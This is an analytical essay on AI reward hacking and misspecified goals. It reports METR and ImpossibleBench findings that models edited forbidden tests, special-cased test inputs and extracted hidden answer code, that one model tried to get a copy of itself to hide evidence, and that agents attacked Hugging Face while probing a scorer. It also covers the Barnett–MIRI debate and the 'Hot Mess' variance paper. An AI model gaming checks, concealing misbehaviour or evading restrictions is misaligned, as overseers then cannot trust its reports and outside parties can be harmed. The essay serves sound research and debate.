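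How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of tasks, but in about 30% of runs on AI research tasks, including every run of one task. On the research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made shortcuts easier to find and may have given o3 the idea of using them. An agent whose final goal was a high score would presumably have looked for shortcuts on every task, though it might not have found as many when it couldn't see the scoring program.

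METR's simpler explanation is that o3 probably learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned rewards, and kept doing it on these tests even though its scores earned none. It might also have treated the tests as puzzles in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. METR admits that its story about helping scientists was somewhat contrived and probably looked that way to o3, so the 14 runs don't show that o3 would cheat real scientists.

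People who attempted the same tasks rarely cheated in this way. METR knew of only one case, even though it paid participants more for better scores. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing so. But the result fits the earlier suggestion that people usually learn to understand rules and care about them at the same time, which may not be true of machines.

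Language models also differ in how often they cheat. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a forum post, compared five models in four situations, using another language model as the judge. o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7. All five could presumably understand a plain request, so differences in understanding probably don't explain why some cheated more.

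### Tests that contradict the task

It can be hard to tell cheating from an honest mistake. In some of METR's runs, a model tried to read answers to a programming contest that didn't exist, and METR had to decide whether this counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided much of this ambiguity by giving models tasks that they could pass only by violating the written instructions.

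The researchers took problems from two established collections and changed the automated tests. One problem was to write a program that counts the numbers in a given range that meet certain conditions. For one range, the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the written description and not to change the tests. A program that followed the description would therefore fail, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

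GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of these impossible tests when the problems came from large software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short and self-contained. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote programs that recognized the input in the altered test and returned the answer that test required, or programs that counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answers accordingly. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because a model that writes a program to give a wrong answer in one special case usually has some grasp of the right answer.

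The instructions mattered much more here than in METR's study. Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings, and the strictest told the model to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. In a separate experiment, they let the model end the task by asking a human to intervene.

| Model and problems | Change | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
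| GPT-5, large projects | Stricter instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | Stricter instructions | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, large projects | Option to ask for a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, large projects | Option to ask for a human | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The high rates under loose instructions are weak evidence that the models disregarded what people wanted. The loosest version asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. No program could do both, so a model that passed the tests still did half of what was asked. The 54% rate is stronger evidence because GPT-5 cheated that often even after clear instructions to stop, though in a large project it may sometimes have failed to notice that the tests contradicted the description.

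The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of passing tests. A model with only that goal would have no reason to call for help, since doing so ended the task without a pass, but GPT-5 usually did when offered the option. Its cheating looks more like a habit that is strong when the only choices are to pass or keep failing, and much weaker when there is an acceptable way to stop.

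More capable models generally cheated more in this study, so the problem might grow with intelligence. But the newer Claude models cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training can evidently counteract this trend. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, although the models then did somewhat worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the problems.

### Cheating in 2026

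In June 2026, a year after its study of o3, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, to estimate its *time horizon*. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

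The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. They show that reward hacking did not fade as models became more capable. But they measure ability, so the gap between them doesn't show how strongly the model was motivated to cheat rather than do the work. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks may have affected how often the model cheated.

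GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to hide its misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal the evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might just have learned to avoid detection.

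METR thinks outsiders could tell an honest model from a careful deceiver if they had deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't give them. So METR doesn't go quite as far as saying that no result could ever count in a model's favour, which a sceptic might complain follows from treating bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as suspicious. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

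In the most serious incident, which took place outside any test of this kind of cheating, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. This supports one part of the paperclip story, because agents with a trivial aim harmed an uninvolved company. The incident doesn't show that the agents had a final goal that would have outlasted the evaluation, and their aim made sense only while there was a score to earn.

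### Barnett's case that language models do what people mean

Failures like these attract attention partly because language models usually respond sensibly. If someone asks one for help cleaning a kitchen, it won't suggest burning down the house, even though that would get rid of the mess. Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of Mechanize, argues that this good sense is evidence against some of the older warnings about AI.

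Barnett addresses *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) to Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agrees that they never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values, and that getting a machine to care about those values is a separate problem, which language models haven't solved. His argument concerns a third task, which he calls value identification and defines as producing a function that people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome would be.

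A machine that knows exactly what people value might still lie about it or refuse to answer. But GPT-4, the leading OpenAI model when Barnett was writing, gives reasonable answers to most ethical questions and generally does what its users intend. Barnett concludes that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers expected this to be much harder. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail in that way. Looking back a year later, he wrote that AI safety theorists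 around 2015 commonly imagined a machine pursuing its stated goal to a destructive extreme, whereas language models usually act on what the user meant.

This is good evidence against the factory version of the paperclip story, in which a manager's careless order leads to disaster. A manager who gave that order to a language model today would most likely get a production plan and perhaps a question about the budget. The evidence also fits Loosemore's expectation that one badly worded statement would not determine the behaviour of a context-sensitive system.

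### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's essay that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because a complicated target is harder and more dangerous to get into a machine's preferences than a simple one.

Barnett replied that he had never accused Yudkowsky of the mistake Yudkowsky was denying. A reader who tried to reconcile their positions suggested that a language model might make the target simple after all. Designers could write a very short program that queries GPT about what is good and acts on the answer, so they would not need to describe human values in full. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his side of the discussion.

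Bensinger objected that a program could also be very short if it dialed a random telephone number and asked whoever answered what is good. That person would know a great deal about human values, but nobody thinks such a program solves part of the problem of making AI safe. He argued that for GPT-4 to be important good news, somebody has to explain how to use its answers to shape the goals of a more powerful machine.

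The telephone comparison is a little unfair to Barnett, because developers can have a language model score millions of answers during training, which they couldn't do by telephoning a stranger. This is also more practical than writing a definition of human happiness by hand, which Hibbard's critics assumed he would have to do in some form.

But the language model's score is then another measure for the trained system to exploit. METR expects something like reward hacking wherever a system learns from rewards, because the system may learn to convince the judge instead of doing what people wanted. The danger also grows as the system searches through more plans. Suppose a judge scores plans from 0 to 10 and never gives a sensible plan more than 9, but one plan in 10,000 is a harmful one that it mistakenly scores 10. A system that proposes one plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing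 one of these mistakes. A more powerful system that compares a million plans and picks the one with the highest score will find about a hundred of them and almost certainly choose one.

The judge is equally reliable in both cases. Real systems don't propose plans at random, and developers can improve the judge or limit the search, so the figures don't measure how likely a disaster is. But they show why good behaviour on ordinary requests is only limited evidence of how a machine will behave when it searches much harder for ways to raise its score.

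Another reader asked what evidence anyone could have for the assumption, common among Barnett's critics, that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't act on preferences of its own. If training reliably changes how a model behaves, for instance by making it flatter users less, that seems to be some evidence that training can also change what motivates it. To rule this out, the critics would need knowledge of the model's internal workings that they mostly don't have.

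One commenter accepted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that they care robustly. A model might also care about other things, such as predicting text accurately. It might have learned to value human approval instead of what people want. Or its concern might break down during a long, difficult task. The results of Zhong and colleagues illustrate this doubt fairly well. GPT-5 almost always followed the written description when the problem was short and the instructions were strict, but did so much less often in a large project after repeated failures. Across all the models in the study, letting them try again after failing a test raised the average cheating rate in the large projects from 33% to 38%.

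Several commenters recalled that Yudkowsky had expected machines to understand human language only shortly before they became superintelligent, or afterwards. In 2010 he praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. But he denied that their early arrival removed a major part of the problem, and asked for concrete examples of how early language ability would help.

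One commenter suggested having machines do their reasoning in written language, so that people can read it. In METR's work with o3, researchers read the model's reasoning and found plans to cheat. This wouldn't have been possible with the boat-racing program. METR cautions that the method may stop working if developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because OpenAI found that such training sometimes taught models to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. In 2026 METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol this way.

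Barnett's actual claim seems largely right. People now have a cheap and fairly reliable way to get a machine's opinion on whether a plan is acceptable, and many earlier discussions of AI risk implicitly assumed they wouldn't. But that doesn't mean machines will stay within what people have authorized. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR mentions a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions, presumably compared with earlier models. A model has to understand a restriction to work out how to get around it, so better understanding of language wouldn't have prevented those attempts.

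### Steady and erratic failures

A paperclip maximizer would fail consistently, because everything it did would serve the same wrong goal. Experiments in 2021 and 2022 with a video game called CoinRun produced an early example of this kind of failure. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. Going right had always led to the coin during training, so the program would have been rewarded for pursuing either goal. But the program was far too simple to know what its designers meant, and current systems may fail differently.

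In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the error in language models is consistent. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its average answer, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. They call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

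For an invented example, suppose an office needs 100 boxes of paperclips and three systems place the order many times:

| Orders placed | Average order | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 140 | 140 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 or 140, equally often | 100 | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 100 or 140, equally often | 120 | 400 | 400 | 0.5 |

The system that always orders 140 boxes might have a goal of its own, such as filling the cupboard, but the one that orders 60 as often as 140 doesn't seem to be aiming at anything in particular.

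Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This might be because harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more erratic but about as accurate.

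The effect of model size was less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. A machine with a steady goal that required it to keep running would have had a consistent reason to object or to hide its objection.

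Hägele and colleagues predict from results like these that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. If they are right, the paperclip maximizer is a misleading picture of what is likely to go wrong, though it could still happen.

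In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong soon after the paper appeared, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper switches between two meanings of "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has no consistent aims, but in the paper, a model is incoherent if its mistakes vary. RobertM added that the experiments couldn't justify conclusions about future AI even if they had produced the opposite results.

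The distinction matters because an agent can behave unpredictably while pursuing a steady goal. In the study of impossible tests, GPT-5 and o3 each used four different methods of cheating, and each method accounted for more than 14% of their cheating on one set of problems. Someone who looked only at the code would see a lot of variance, but all four methods passed the test. An error can also be consistent without a hidden goal behind it, as when a model always gives the same wrong date for a battle.

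Two further posts criticize how the paper interprets its data. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle which conclusion is correct, since an association between long reasoning and erratic errors could have several explanations. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Both points are reasonable. A model that loses track of a long calculation and one that guesses when unsure would both produce varied answers, but a better memory would make only the first more reliable.

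Error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from variance, can rise even as AI companies compete to build systems that can work on a task for longer and longer. A commenter on RobertM's post found the idea of growing incoherence absurd because of that competition. Suppose an older system has a total error of 40, with 20 from variance and 20 from bias, and a newer one has a total error of 10, with 8 from variance and 2 from bias. The newer system is more reliable on both counts, even though its error-incoherence is 0.8 rather than 0.5.

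Another limitation is that most of the tasks in these experiments were short and had a known right answer, and none gave a model control of anything useful for pursuing a goal of its own. The results are better evidence about how models get things wrong than about what a model would do with power. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since trained much more capable ones to work for longer.

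Developers also have commercial reasons to remove erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from the same model made its remaining errors less erratic, as did letting it reason for longer. In the invented example, if the office averaged ten independent orders from the system that asks for 100 or 140 boxes, the variance would fall from 400 to 40, but the squared bias would still be 400, so about 91% of the remaining error would be consistent. Where averaging works, it reduces erratic errors but doesn't correct a wrong aim. It is harder to use when a system takes actions that nobody can undo, so it won't make every erratic agent steady.
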